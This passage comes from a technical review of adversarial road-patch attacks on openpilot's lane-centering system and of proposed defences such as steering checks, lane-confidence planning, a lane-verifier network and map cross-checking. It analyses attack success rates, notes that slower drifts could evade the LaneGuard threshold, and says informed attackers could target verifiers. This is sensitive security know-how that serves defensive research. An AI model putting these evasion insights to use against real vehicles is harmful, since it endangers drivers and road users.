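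The same cubic growth leaves very little time for an automatic correction. If a check reacts after time T and the car then steers back under the same rate limit until it is parallel to its lane again, the total deviation is 2v²rT³/(Ln), twelve times the deviation at time T. To stay inside the line, the car would have to start correcting within about 0.34 seconds on the highway at 65 mph and 0.32 seconds on the local road at 45 mph, or roughly six camera frames in both cases. It would also need a way to determine the correct heading without relying on the false lane lines.

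### Gradual only from frame to frame

The desired steering angle does not fit the description of a gradual drift within normal bounds, although the actuated angle could be described that way because it never exceeds the rate limit.

Sato and colleagues tested the attack by printing a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointing OpenPilot's dashcam at them. The patch sharply bent the detected lane lines and changed the software's steering command from 0.9° right to 24.5° left, close to the 23.4° predicted from the digital design. The command stayed between 20° and 25° left under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of a dim sunset to an overcast midday.

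A fixed range check would have trouble catching this request, because 24.5° is an ordinary steering angle on a slow, tight bend. A speed-dependent check that allows 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration would permit only about 17° at 45 mph and 8° at 65 mph, given the wheelbase and steering ratio assumed above. It would flag the request at either speed, as soon as the software made it.

How well a rate check would work depends on how quickly the desired angle changes from 1° right to 24° left, and the miniature test can't show this because the camera stood still. Even if the change took ten frames, it would average 2.5° per frame, twice what the car can carry out. With the camera in the centre of the lane, the desired angle then stayed between 25.6° and 26.0° at distances equivalent to 9 m to 5 m from the patch. A rate check on the desired angle could therefore detect the attack only during the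 initial change.

The difference between the desired and the actuated angle lasts longer. If the desired angle jumps by 25° at once, the steering needs a second to catch up, and the rate limit clips the command in the same direction throughout. A check could count how long the clipping continues without an extra sensor, since the software already has both angles. An evasive swerve also causes clipping, but several consecutive frames of it should be rare on a straight highway. Nobody appears to have measured how rare, so the check's false positive rate is unknown.

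Checks later in the pipeline detect the attack too late or not at all. A rate check on the actuated steering angle raises no alarm, because each step is within the permitted limit. The speed-dependent range check raises an alarm, but at 45 mph the angle takes 0.68 seconds to pass the 17° limit, and by then the car is 23 cm off its path and still turning away. A check on measured lateral acceleration with the same 3 m/s² limit would react no sooner. (A later section covers attacks specific to limits on acceleration and its rate of change.) The detected lane lines, at the start of the pipeline, are wrong from the first affected frame, but showing this requires an independent source such as a road map.

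The measured attack is gradual only from one frame to the next. It takes the car out of its lane in under a second and requires a steering request far too large for a straight road.

A slower attack would fit the description better. Spreading the same 0.735 m over the full 2.5 seconds at 45 mph would use about 6% of the permitted steering rate. The steering wheel would turn by 4° in total and lateral acceleration would peak at 0.7 m/s², which is well within ordinary driving, and none of the range or rate checks above would flag it. Sato and colleagues did not test whether a printed patch could produce a bend that small and steady, and their attack did not require one.

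### Four tests, each with a part missing

The evidence comes from four settings that cover different parts of the chain from a patch on the road to the car's motion. No single experiment tested how a full-size patch on a real road affects a moving car.

| Setting | Patch | Input to the steering software | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Digital | Recorded images, warped to fit the car's new position | Bicycle model | 97.5–100% success, 0.89–0.90 s on average |
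| Miniature road | Printed at 1:12 | Real dashcam images | None | 24.5° left requested, against 0.9° right |
| Driving simulator | Digital | Simulated images | Simulated physics | Collision in every run |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | None | Prepared false lane lines | Real car | 10 collisions in 10 runs |

The recorded drives come from a public dataset of a RAV4 travelling between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues picked 40 ten-second clips without close traffic, half from highways and half from local roads, and attacked each one to the left and to the right. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when the car's position differed from the predicted path by an average of 1 m, so small random steering corrections are unlikely to work as a defence.

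The goal of the attack in the simulator was to make the car hit a concrete barrier beside a highway or an oncoming truck on a local road. The car started from 18 positions, some almost on the lane line. Each time, OpenPilot first steered back to the centre of the lane, then turned left once the patch took effect. The attack took 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Both times are longer than the formula's minimum for the deviations the car reached (0.79 seconds for 0.76 m and 0.91 seconds for 0.55 m). Without the patch, the car strayed by less than 2 cm on average.

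For the real-car test, the researchers changed OpenPilot's code to replace the lane model's live output with false lane lines from the simulator. They drove on a little-used dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times head-on and five times with its side, and in none of the ten normal runs. This shows that a real steering system and a real car respond to false lane lines much as the simulations predict. It doesn't show that a patch would produce those lines at full scale, with a moving camera, vibration and real sunlight. The false lines also followed a fixed sequence regardless of what the car did, so only the simulations tested whether a patch keeps working as the view changes. Sato and colleagues list the lack of a full-scale test as a limitation, citing safety and their lack of access to a private test track.

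### Safety features that shared the error

The Camry had four other driver-assistance features switched on, and none prevented a collision. OpenPilot's lane departure warning never sounded. It measures how close the car comes to the detected lane lines, which the attack had falsified, so the car appeared to be staying in its lane. Tightening the threshold of such a check would not help, because its reference comes from the attacked signal.

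Toyota's forward collision warning, which did not depend on OpenPilot's lane detection, sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Adaptive cruise control detected no vehicle ahead and did nothing. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota set it conservatively to avoid braking unnecessarily. Designers of steering checks face the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

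In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested such features in a newer version, openpilot 0.9.7, using a simulator at 50 mph in six traffic situations. They added emergency braking, a filter that blocks commands outside fixed limits, and a simulated driver who steers back to the centre 2.5 seconds after either a lane departure warning or the predicted distance to a lane line falling below 0.5 m. Attacks on steering remained hard to stop, though drivers with quicker reactions prevented notably more of them. The researchers also found that emergency braking could prevent some of these accidents, but that it needs its own sensor to be dependable.

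Chen and colleagues, however, changed the path curvature that the network predicted, by amounts taken from earlier studies, instead of using a patch. Their results therefore show what would happen if a patch worked on the newer network, but not whether one would work. The method may also overstate how well the lane departure warning works, because changing only the curvature would leave the detected lane lines correct, whereas a real patch bends them too.

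### Filtering the image

Sato and colleagues also tried to remove the patch's effect before the image reached the network. They tested five filters: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, blurring, and an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it from what it learned about normal roads). Every filter could weaken the attack if set strongly enough, but strong filtering also made the car leave its lane in ordinary driving. At settings where the car stayed in its lane on every normal drive, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios.

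Filters of this kind work by disrupting faint pixel patterns, but the road patch's pattern is coarse and strong. This probably also weakens the most successful steering check in the previous section, Deng and colleagues' comparison of a network's outputs on the original and simplified images. If the patch steers the car off the road even after filtering, both outputs may be wrong in the same way.

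### Other lane detectors

In *WIP: On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2022) connected four other published lane detectors to OpenPilot's steering controller. One detector labels every pixel as line or background, another picks one point per image row, a third fits a curve directly, and the fourth adjusts a set of straight candidate lines. They attacked each detector in 40 highway scenarios, using both a road patch and a single painted white line. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the car moved more than 0.735 m in the chosen direction within 2.5 seconds. The column without an attack gives the share in which it strayed that far from the human driver's path.

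| Lane detector | No attack | Road patch | Painted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel labels (SCNN) | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| One point per row (UltraFast) | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| Fitted curve (PolyLaneNet) | 5% | 48% | 30% |
| Straight candidates (LaneATT) | 20% | 78% | 90% |

All four detectors are vulnerable, but three of them drove badly in at least a fifth of the scenarios even with no patch on the road (first column), so part of their weakness may come from a poor match with the controller or the camera. The curve-fitting detector was the steadiest and the hardest to attack, although it had the lowest accuracy on a standard lane-detection benchmark. OpenPilot also used curve fitting.

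Road patches transfer between networks much more easily than digital perturbations of steering networks, few of which worked on a network other than their target. This makes a second network less promising as an independent reference. When Sato and Chen tested a patch made for one detector on another, it pushed the car more than 0.735 m to one side or the other in 48% to 95% of scenarios, depending on the pair. Sato and colleagues found an average of 63% between three older versions of OpenPilot's own network. A designer therefore can't assume that a second detector will be right, although the two may be wrong by different amounts or in different directions, and a comparison could detect the difference.

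### Stickers in front of a Tesla

The best-known road test on a commercial car is older and used a different method. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) tested a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. A few small stickers on the ground at an intersection made the car detect a lane line that led into the oncoming lane, and the car followed it.

The intersection had no painted lines to conflict with the stickers, and Sato and colleagues point out that lane centering is not meant for such places. When they drew false white lines on roads with proper markings, the best of these lines succeeded in about 54% of scenarios, compared with 100% for a patch of the same size. Tencent's researchers also hid an existing lane line from the Tesla, but only with markings that they thought any driver would notice, and they concluded that the car's lane detection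 was robust in that respect. A Tesla spokesperson called the sticker attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published no steering angles from the drive. Following a smooth false line across an intersection probably takes no more steering than following a real one, so a check on steering range or rate would probably have found little to flag. The researchers suggested a semantic check, in which a car ignores a lane it knows leads into oncoming traffic. Ju (2024), in lecture slides on a follow-up study by Jing and colleagues, describes the underlying weakness as over-sensitivity, with the software treating faint road stickers as valid lanes.

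Little public evidence about commercial systems has appeared since then. UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*, a 2021 announcement, reports that the university's researchers told 13 companies about the road patch and that 10 replied and began to investigate, but it gives no findings from their investigations. The researchers could inspect the code of only one production system, OpenPilot, and no full-scale road patch test on a Tesla, GM or Toyota system appears to have followed.

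### What has changed in openpilot

Sato and colleagues attacked versions of OpenPilot that are long out of date. Their main results are for 0.7.0, and their simulator ran 0.6.6. The newer models do not steer by lane lines, so distorting the detected lines no longer changes the path by itself. An attacker would have to mislead the network that plans the path. That network uses the same kind of camera images, and the previous section described several attacks on networks that steer directly.

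The current policy also uses a longer history of frames, covering two seconds of driving at five frames per second, according to *openpilot 0.11*. If an attack worked as fast as the one on version 0.7.0, about half of those frames would still show the road from before the patch took effect when the attack ended. The earlier frames might soften a sudden change in steering, or only delay it. During training, comma.ai disturbs the simulated car's steering and sideways acceleration so that the policy learns to recover. This should help against gusts and worn steering parts, where the camera shows the error correctly, but it is less likely to help when the camera image itself is misleading.

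After this change, a check could compare the detected lane lines with the planned path, which would have been nearly pointless in 2019. But both come from the same cameras, so a patch might shift them together. Checks on the requested steering would work as before, because they do not depend on how the software arrived at its request. Nobody seems to have published a road patch test on any of these newer models. The simulation by Chen and colleagues comes closest, but it assumed the patch's effect.

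## Using lane confidence and recent predictions to resist the road patch

Most of the checks so far look for something wrong in the steering. Liang and colleagues observed a fall in lane confidence, which gave an earlier sign of the road patch. Largely the same team then built a defence that reacts to this fall.

### Half a second of warning

OpenPilot gave each lane line a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the drive that Liang and colleagues simulated, the patch began 40 m along the road, and both scores fell when the car was at about 30 m. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the speed in the team's later tests, the car would reach the patch half a second later. That is too little time for a driver, who needs about 2.5 seconds to react, but it could be enough for an automatic response. On a clean road, or with a patch too weak to work, the scores hardly changed.

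However, the confidence scores indicate whether a lane line is present, not whether the detected curve has the right shape. *GFSR* (2026), which describes a newer lane detector, identifies the same weakness in ordinary confidence scores and adds an estimate of how well each predicted line overlaps the true one. This estimate might be a better alarm signal, although the network would still compute it from the misleading image.

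### A fallback that shared the error

OpenPilot's planner already relied more on the predicted path and less on the lane lines when lane confidence was low. That makes sense on a road with worn markings. Under the patch, however, the two lane lines and the predicted path all leaned left, and the drop in confidence made the planner rely more on a path that would have taken the car into the opposite lane.

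As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the patch shifts the centre of the detected lane 0.5 m to the left at some point ahead, and shifts the predicted path 1 m to the left. If the lane lines get 90% of the weight and the predicted path gets the rest, the desired path is 0.55 m off at that point. If the lane lines get 20%, it is 0.9 m off.

The fallback does harm only if the predicted path bends further than the lane lines. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the drive with fixed weights, so nobody knows how much harm it did. It could not have saved the car in any case, because all three curves came from one network processing the same images.

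### Planning with uncertain lane lines

The team's replacement for this fallback appears in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, by Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021). It starts by combining the scores l and r of the left and right lines into an overall confidence:

c = l + r − l·r.

If the scores were independent probabilities, c would be the chance that at least one line is right. When c falls below a threshold, the system treats the input as very noisy or under attack. One high score is enough to keep c high (scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.91), so c falls below the threshold only when both scores drop, as they did in the simulated drive.

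The system also estimates how far off each of the 192 points on a lane line might be. Part of the error is data uncertainty, which comes from noise in the image. The network predicts it along with each point's position, and learns to do so by minimising

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

where μ is the predicted position, y the true position and σ the predicted uncertainty. A wrong position with a small σ makes the second term large, while a large σ everywhere makes the first term large.

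Model uncertainty arises when a scene is unlike the training data. To estimate it, the system runs the network 20 times on the same image, randomly switching off parts of it with a probability of 20%, and measures how much the predicted positions vary. The total variance is the sum of the two:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model.

Each detected line then moves inwards by σ_total. Because uncertainty grows with distance, the shifted lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a triangle, which the system treats as the safe area. A weighted average of the shifted lines gives a new path, with more weight on the less uncertain line. The system blends this with OpenPilot's original path:

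desired path = (1 − c) × new path + c × original path.

At a confidence of 0.3, for example, the new path gets 70% of the weight. The controller also penalises positions close to or beyond the edges of the triangle, and the car brakes towards a set minimum speed. Braking gives the driver more time, but it would not keep the car in its lane by itself, because in the bicycle model a given steering angle produces the same curve at any speed.

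Finally, the system caches the lane detector's last seven outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds. When confidence is low, the planner uses the most confident of the seven instead of the latest. A slightly old output should still be useful because each one describes about 100 m of road, and the car travels only a few metres in 0.35 seconds.

The paper's printed algorithm contradicts its text on one point. The algorithm's first condition selects OpenPilot's original path when confidence is below the threshold and the blended path when confidence is above it. The text supports the reverse, and the steps above follow the text because only that version makes sense as a defence.

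The preprint and the published version also differ in how they use the cache. In the published algorithm, the stored output's confidence replaces the current confidence, so the system neither blends the paths nor brakes while a confident output remains in the cache. In the preprint, the current low confidence still applies, so blending and braking both start immediately.

### What the reweighting can correct

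The weighted average does less than it seems to. Let m be the centre of the detected lane, w half its width, and σ_L and σ_R the uncertainties of the left and right lines, with left as the positive direction. The shifted lines lie at m + w − σ_L and m − w + σ_R. If the ratio between the uncertainties is the same all along the road, the inward shifts cancel out in the average, which leaves

new path = m + w(σ_R − σ_L)/(σ_R + σ_L).

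With equal uncertainties, the new path is m, the centre of the false lane. The average corrects a bend to the left only if the left line is more uncertain than the right. If the left line is twice as uncertain in a 3.6 m lane, the path moves 0.6 m to the right. The same shift would happen on a clean road with a worn left line, so before blending, a car with 0.735 m to spare would be aiming 0.6 m off centre.

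In the example that Jiao and colleagues plot, neither the safe area nor the desired path leans left under attack. Either the uncertainties differed in a way that helped, or the lines averaged over the 20 runs were less bent than the originals. The paper does not separate the effects of the new path, the modified controller and the braking, so it's hard to tell which kept the car in its lane.

### Results at a single speed

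Jiao and colleagues first tested the defence on recorded images of a straight four-lane highway, using the bicycle model to simulate the car's motion at 20 m/s. The patch pushed the original OpenPilot more than 1.5 m off its path. The defence cut the maximum lateral deviation by about 66.8%, to roughly 0.5 m if the original figure was close to 1.5 m. Adding the cache helped, but the paper shows its separate effect only as a curve.

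They then ran OpenPilot in a closed-loop driving simulator and varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels the attack could alter. The table shows how much the defence reduced the maximum deviation.

| Share of pixels altered | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |

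In these tests, the car strayed by 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original software and by 0.1 to 0.4 m with the defence. The defended car would stay inside a highway lane. On a narrow local road, where Sato and colleagues count 0.285 m as a lane departure, the largest deviations with the defence would still count as successful attacks. The defence performed worst with the patch at 40 m, regardless of the share of pixels the attack altered, and the paper does not explain why. It also does not report the number of runs or the spread for each setting, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

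Jiao and colleagues say they moved to a simulator partly because recorded images fix the speed and the frame rate. Yet all their published simulator results are for 20 m/s, and none vary the frame rate. Speed probably matters, because if confidence always falls 10 m before the patch, a car at 30 m/s has only a third of a second of warning.

### How long the cache lasts

The cache helps only while it still holds an output from before the patch took effect. It holds seven outputs, including the newest, so six earlier ones remain when confidence falls. The last of these is gone after six more frames, or 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m.

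In the simulated drive, confidence fell at about 30 m, so the last good output would drop out of the cache at about 36 m, before the car reached the patch at 40 m. If confidence stays low across the whole 96 m patch, the car drives for another five seconds with only low-confidence outputs to choose from, and the most confident of them may be as wrong as the rest.

The patch may affect the network's outputs even before lane confidence drops, because the camera can see the patch from further away. High confidence therefore does not guarantee that those earlier outputs are unaffected.

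The cache can at best delay the attack. Adding 0.3 seconds to the average success time of 0.887 seconds gives about 1.2 seconds, still less than half the average driver's reaction time. The cache should work well against a single corrupted frame or brief glare, but the rate limit already makes a single bad frame almost harmless.

A longer memory would have to cover 106 m, from the fall in confidence to the end of the patch, or 5.3 seconds at 20 m/s. The car could in principle follow a remembered lane for that long, using its speed and heading sensors to track its movement. But a constant heading error of 0.4° would put it 0.735 m off course after 106 m. The patches in the main tests by Sato and colleagues were only 24 to 36 m long. With the same 10 m of warning, the longest patch would require 46 m of driving from memory, and the car could tolerate a heading error of about 0.9°. That seems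 more achievable, at least on a straight road without traffic.

### False alarms and informed attackers

Jiao and colleagues report neither the confidence threshold they used nor a false positive rate. With no patch on the highway, their defended system stayed in the centre of the lane, but one straight, well-marked road is an easy test. Worn paint, snow and roadworks can make lane lines hard to detect. Low confidence leads to emergency braking in this design, so frequent false alarms would be dangerous.

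A designer could choose the threshold from data. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) does this for a simulated steering network by recording uncertainty scores during normal driving, fitting a gamma distribution to them, and setting the threshold to keep the expected false alarm rate below a chosen level. The study treats false alarms as less serious than missed failures, which may be reasonable for a warning but is less so for hard braking on a highway.

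*OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping systems driving on public roads, includes OpenPilot's lane confidence. Researchers could use it to measure how often confidence falls without an attack, although the confidence values probably come from a newer network than the one in the patch experiments.

The results also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The patch was designed to bend the detected lane, and the fall in confidence was a side effect. Nobody seems to have tested whether a printed patch could bend the lane while keeping confidence high. The confidence score mostly reflects whether a line exists, so a badly bent line might still score high.

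*AdROD* (2026) reports this kind of test for object detection. Its defence runs several versions of a detector and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Attackers who took this rule into account and tried to reduce the disagreement did not produce a stronger attack. Pushing too hard for agreement even made the patch worse at hiding objects from an undefended detector. If road patches faced a similar trade-off, lane confidence would be a much more trustworthy signal, but the result may not carry over because a road patch bends the detected lane line rather than hiding an object.

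*AD²*, by contrast, assumes the attacker does not know about its detector and leaves switching to a backup controller after an alarm for future work.

### Newer uses of uncertainty

The recent controller most similar to this defence is the one Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025) present in *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*. It estimates the road's centre line from camera and depth images, then generates several other plausible road shapes within a given distance of that estimate. It looks for one sequence of commands that keeps the car on the road in all of them. On simulated miniature tracks, without attacks, the car stayed closer to the true centre line than with an ordinary controller.

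Trisovic and colleagues set D in advance, from the largest error they measured on representative drives. A patch that bends the centre line by more than D would put the true road outside the range that the controller considers. They suggest adjusting D during the drive, making it larger when the fitted line matches the measured points poorly. This should help with noisy images, but a smooth false lane would match its own points well, so D would stay small.

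A drop in steering confidence may come too late to resist the patch. *CARIL* (2025) describes a driving network whose confidence in its steering was 95% while the car was well inside its lane and 47% once it had started to leave. The drop triggers a correction, which is useful against ordinary errors. OpenPilot's lane confidence, by contrast, fell before the car moved sideways.

Other work uses uncertainty or robust control for everyday driving. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes data uncertainty in an end-to-end planner to deal with ambiguous or poorly visible scenes. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) presents a controller that removes lasting errors on tight curves. If the camera detects a false lane, a controller like this could follow it more accurately.

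The design by Jiao and colleagues would not fit today's openpilot, which no longer has the parts they modified. A monitor could still track the confidence of the lane lines drawn on the screen and warn the driver or slow the car. Nobody appears to have published results on whether that confidence still falls in front of a patch.

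## Checking detected lanes against the image and a road map

The confidence scores and stored outputs in the previous section came from the network that the patch had misled. Two other defences compare the detected lane with a second source. One uses a separate network to look for paint in the camera image where the lane line should be, and the other uses a road map.

### What a second source adds

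A rate check on the detected lane can miss gradual changes, just as one on the steering can. If a false lane shifts 2 m to the left over one second and then stays there, it moves only 10 cm per camera frame, which is easy to mistake for ordinary jitter.

Comparing the detected lane with a reference, such as the image or a road map, measures eₜ − fₜ, where eₜ is the sideways error of the detected lane and fₜ is the error of the reference. This difference lasts as long as the detected lane is wrong, unless the attack shifts the reference too. If fₜ is large in normal driving, the alarm threshold must also be large to avoid false alarms.

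### A network that looks for paint

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) presents a small network, the lane verifier, that classifies each proposed lane line as real or fake. Its only inputs are the image and the line's coordinates, so it works with any lane detector.

The verifier fits a cubic curve through the coordinates and takes a short row of pixels across the curve at every point. It rotates the rows to horizontal and stacks them into a strip of 128 by 40 pixels. If the curve follows a real lane line, the paint runs straight down the strip, even when the road bends. A three-layer network classifies the strip. This takes about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with the 50 milliseconds between OpenPilot's camera frames.

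For training, Xu and colleagues took real lines from TuSimple, a public set of labelled road images. They made fake lines by drawing curves that start on a real line and veer away from it further ahead.

They tested the verifier on LaneNet, a published lane detector, with three digital attacks. One changed every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Another changed a square of 100 by 100 pixels without limit, like a sticker on the lens. In the third, the square shrank with distance, like a patch on the road about 0.9 m wide. Each attack had two versions, one designed to fool only LaneNet and one designed to fool the verifier too.

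| Attack | Fake lines missed, verifier ignored | Fake lines missed, verifier targeted | Real lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight change to every pixel | 3.9% | 9.8% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Square of fixed size | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9–4.2% |
| Square that shrinks with distance | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.5–5.3% |

The verifier caught over 95% of fake lines when the attacker ignored it, and at least 90% when the attacker also tried to fool it. The informed attacker targeted the lane detector first and then the verifier, and the second step could undo part of the first. Repeating the two steps up to four times made the attack weaker. Attacking both networks at once might work better, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work, so the detection rate could fall below 90%.

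The results for the two squares need more caution. The squares affected LaneNet's output only near them and mostly failed to produce the line the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues cut the strips along that intended line rather than the one LaneNet reported. In a partly successful attack, the reported line would be closer to the real one and might be harder for the verifier to classify.

False alarms are also a problem. The false positive rate applies to each lane line, so a car that checks two lines 20 times a second at a rate of 5% gets two false flags per second on average. Lowering the rate lets more fake lines through. At 1%, the verifier missed 49.6% of fake lines when an informed attacker changed every pixel, and 7% to 10% when the attacker used a square.

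Xu and colleagues did not test the dirty road patch, which covers far more of the lane than their squares. With the patch, the detected lines run across unpainted asphalt, so the strip would probably contain no paint and the verifier might well flag them. False lines made of real paint or stickers are harder to catch, because the strip would show a line down the middle and the verifier does not test whether that line belongs there.

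### The area between lane and route

A map can supply that information because it shows where the road goes. Part of the team behind the road patch developed LaneGuard, a check of this kind. In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary satellite positioning and a free map would be enough, since most cars with lane centering have neither LiDAR nor a detailed lane map.

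LaneGuard takes the driver's planned route from the map and smooths it into a curve. It calculates the car's heading from its current and previous positions, then draws the route as it would appear from the car. Navigation maps usually show the middle of the road and not individual lanes, so LaneGuard shifts the route sideways until it passes through the car. It then measures the area between the shifted route and the centre of the detected lane over the next 20 m:

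δ = ∫₀²⁰ |route(x) − lane centre(x)| dx,

and raises an alarm when δ exceeds a threshold. Because of the shift, LaneGuard compares the shape of the lane with the shape of the road. It can't tell whether the car has already moved into the wrong lane.

Sato and colleagues tested it in simulation on the 80 road patch scenarios from their earlier work, using the lane detection model from OpenPilot 0.7.0. They tried two public maps and two paths they expected to be close to the truth: the human driver's path and one simulated from the lanes OpenPilot detected without an attack.

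| Reference | Attacks detected | Threshold | Average δ under attack | Average δ without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | 89% | 89.8 m² | 141.1 m² | 28.6 m² |
| Google Maps | 89% | 92.3 m² | 143.1 m² | 33.1 m² |
| Human driver's path | 85% | 74.2 m² | 141.0 m² | 28.8 m² |
| Simulated path | 76% | 125.7 m² | 142.9 m² | 43.3 m² |

The public maps did better than either path. Sato and colleagues attribute this to errors in the satellite positions and the motion model. They chose the best threshold for each reference on the same 80 scenarios, so detection of new attacks could be somewhat lower. Without the smoothing, detection fell to 65% with Google Maps, whose route points are dense but noisy, and rose slightly to 91% with OpenStreetMap.

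### Drifts below the threshold

Dividing the area by 20 m gives the average gap between the lane and the route. The OpenStreetMap threshold of 89.8 m² corresponds to an average gap of about 4.5 m, more than the width of a highway lane. A straight false lane that starts at the car would have to diverge from the road by 24° to reach this threshold. A curved one would need a radius of about 15 m, far too tight for any car at highway speed.

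A car can leave its lane with a much smaller gap. The table compares LaneGuard's figures with three drifts at 45 mph, each of 0.735 m, which is enough to reach the line of a highway lane. The calculation uses the steadily increasing steering from the road patch section, and assumes exact positioning and a false lane that continues the curve the car is on. The table gives the area of each drift when the car reaches the line, which is when the area is largest.

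| Case | Area over 20 m | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to the lane line in 5 s | 5 m² | 0.3 m |
| Drift to the lane line in 2.5 s | 11 m² | 0.6 m |
| Average frame without attack | 29 m² | 1.4 m |
| Drift to the lane line in 1 s | 37 m² | 1.8 m |
| LaneGuard's threshold | 90 m² | 4.5 m |
| Average road patch attack | 141 m² | 7.1 m |

All three drifts would pass the check. Even the fastest, which needs the steering to turn at its rate limit throughout, reaches less than half the threshold. LaneGuard detects the road patch because the patch bends the detected lane far more than the car can follow.

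Sato and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep the difference below the threshold, but they argue that such an attack would take longer, giving the driver time to take over. They leave it to future work. The driver may have enough time in the five-second drift but not in the one-second drift, and the 2.5-second drift ends just as an average driver begins to respond.

Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the two slower drifts have smaller areas than an average frame of normal driving. LaneGuard would need a more accurate reference to distinguish these drifts from normal driving.

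### Why the map and the lane disagree

To measure false alarms, Sato and colleagues cut a public set of recorded drives into 30,565 five-second clips. They kept the 11,558 in which the car stayed above 45 km/h and the human driver stayed within 1 m of the path that OpenPilot's lane detection would have produced. This removed lane changes and turns at junctions. They then calculated δ for the first second of each clip, using OpenStreetMap. (The text gives 231,160 frames, or 20 per clip, while the histogram of results shows 57,790, or five per clip.)

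LaneGuard flagged 12% of frames. At 20 frames a second, that is an average of 2.4 false alarms per second, or 8,640 per hour.

The false alarms would not be evenly spaced, however. In one example, LaneGuard matched the car to a point on the map where the road was already curving, when the car was still about 100 m from the curve. At 20 m/s, an error like this could last five seconds and affect 100 frames in a row. If all false alarms came in five-second blocks, there would be about 86 blocks per hour, which is still more than one a minute.

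In another example, the car was pointing slightly to the left of the road's direction, which broke LaneGuard's assumption that the two match. Errors in the calculated heading have the same effect. If LaneGuard calculates the heading from consecutive frames, the two positions are only 1 m apart at 20 m/s. A 14 cm change in the sideways error between them would put the heading off by 8° and produce an area of about 28 m² on a straight road. A 45 cm change would trigger the alarm.

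Sato and colleagues attribute the average gap of about 1.5 m in normal driving to smartphone-grade positioning, which is typically accurate only to within 4.9 m. But shifting the route so that it passes through the car cancels any constant sideways error, so heading errors and wrong matches along the road probably matter more. A motion sensor that measures how fast the car turns would give a steadier heading. Sato and colleagues mention such sensors as a possible improvement but did not use one.

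Sato and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by taking the mean, median, minimum or maximum of δ across frames, using windows of several lengths, but none improved the results. Taking the minimum over a longer window slightly reduced false alarms but missed many more attacks. They suggest that smoothing the route and assuming that the car points along the road make δ almost the same in neighbouring frames, so extra frames add little information.

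The statistics of averages support this. If the noise in each frame has standard deviation σ and any two frames have correlation ρ, the mean of w frames has standard deviation

σ·√((1 + (w − 1)ρ)/w).

Averaging 20 frames reduces the noise by 78% if the frames are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 5% if their correlation is 0.9. The window average and CUSUM tests have the same problem with any reference whose errors last as long as an attack.

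### A minute on the highway

The researchers also ran LaneGuard live in a sedan on a 2 km stretch of highway at about 120 km/h. They simulated the attack by adding the average shift from their patch simulations to the detected lane centre. LaneGuard raised no false alarms and missed the attack four times, each time for a single frame. They conclude that a driver would get a warning within 0.1 seconds.

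Two kilometres at that speed take one minute, or about 1,200 frames. At a false positive rate of 12%, LaneGuard would have flagged about 144 of them, so this highway was clearly easier than the recorded drives. The higher speed may have helped, because the car moves further between frames and position errors distort its heading less. But false alarms cluster, so one minute on one road is weak evidence of the rate over hours of driving. The trial also used the average attack at full strength, so it did not test weaker bends.

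Even with that warning, most drivers could not react to the road patch in time. The car would have to respond by itself, but a route that differs from the true lane by 1.4 m on average is too inaccurate to steer by. Xu and colleagues also leave open what a car should do when their verifier raises an alarm.

### What each reference depends on

The lane verifier is cheap because it uses the car's existing camera, but an attacker who controls the image can try to fool both networks at once. A map that the car builds from its own cameras while driving has the same weakness. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues added realistic changes such as shadows and wet patches to images, and a mapping network lost 57.7% of the road boundaries it had detected in the originals. They also changed the map with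 rough chalk copies of such patterns on a closed road. They suggest cross-checking with LiDAR or radar, but Sato and colleagues point out that lane markings are hard to detect with sensors other than cameras, and that each added sensor gives attackers another target.

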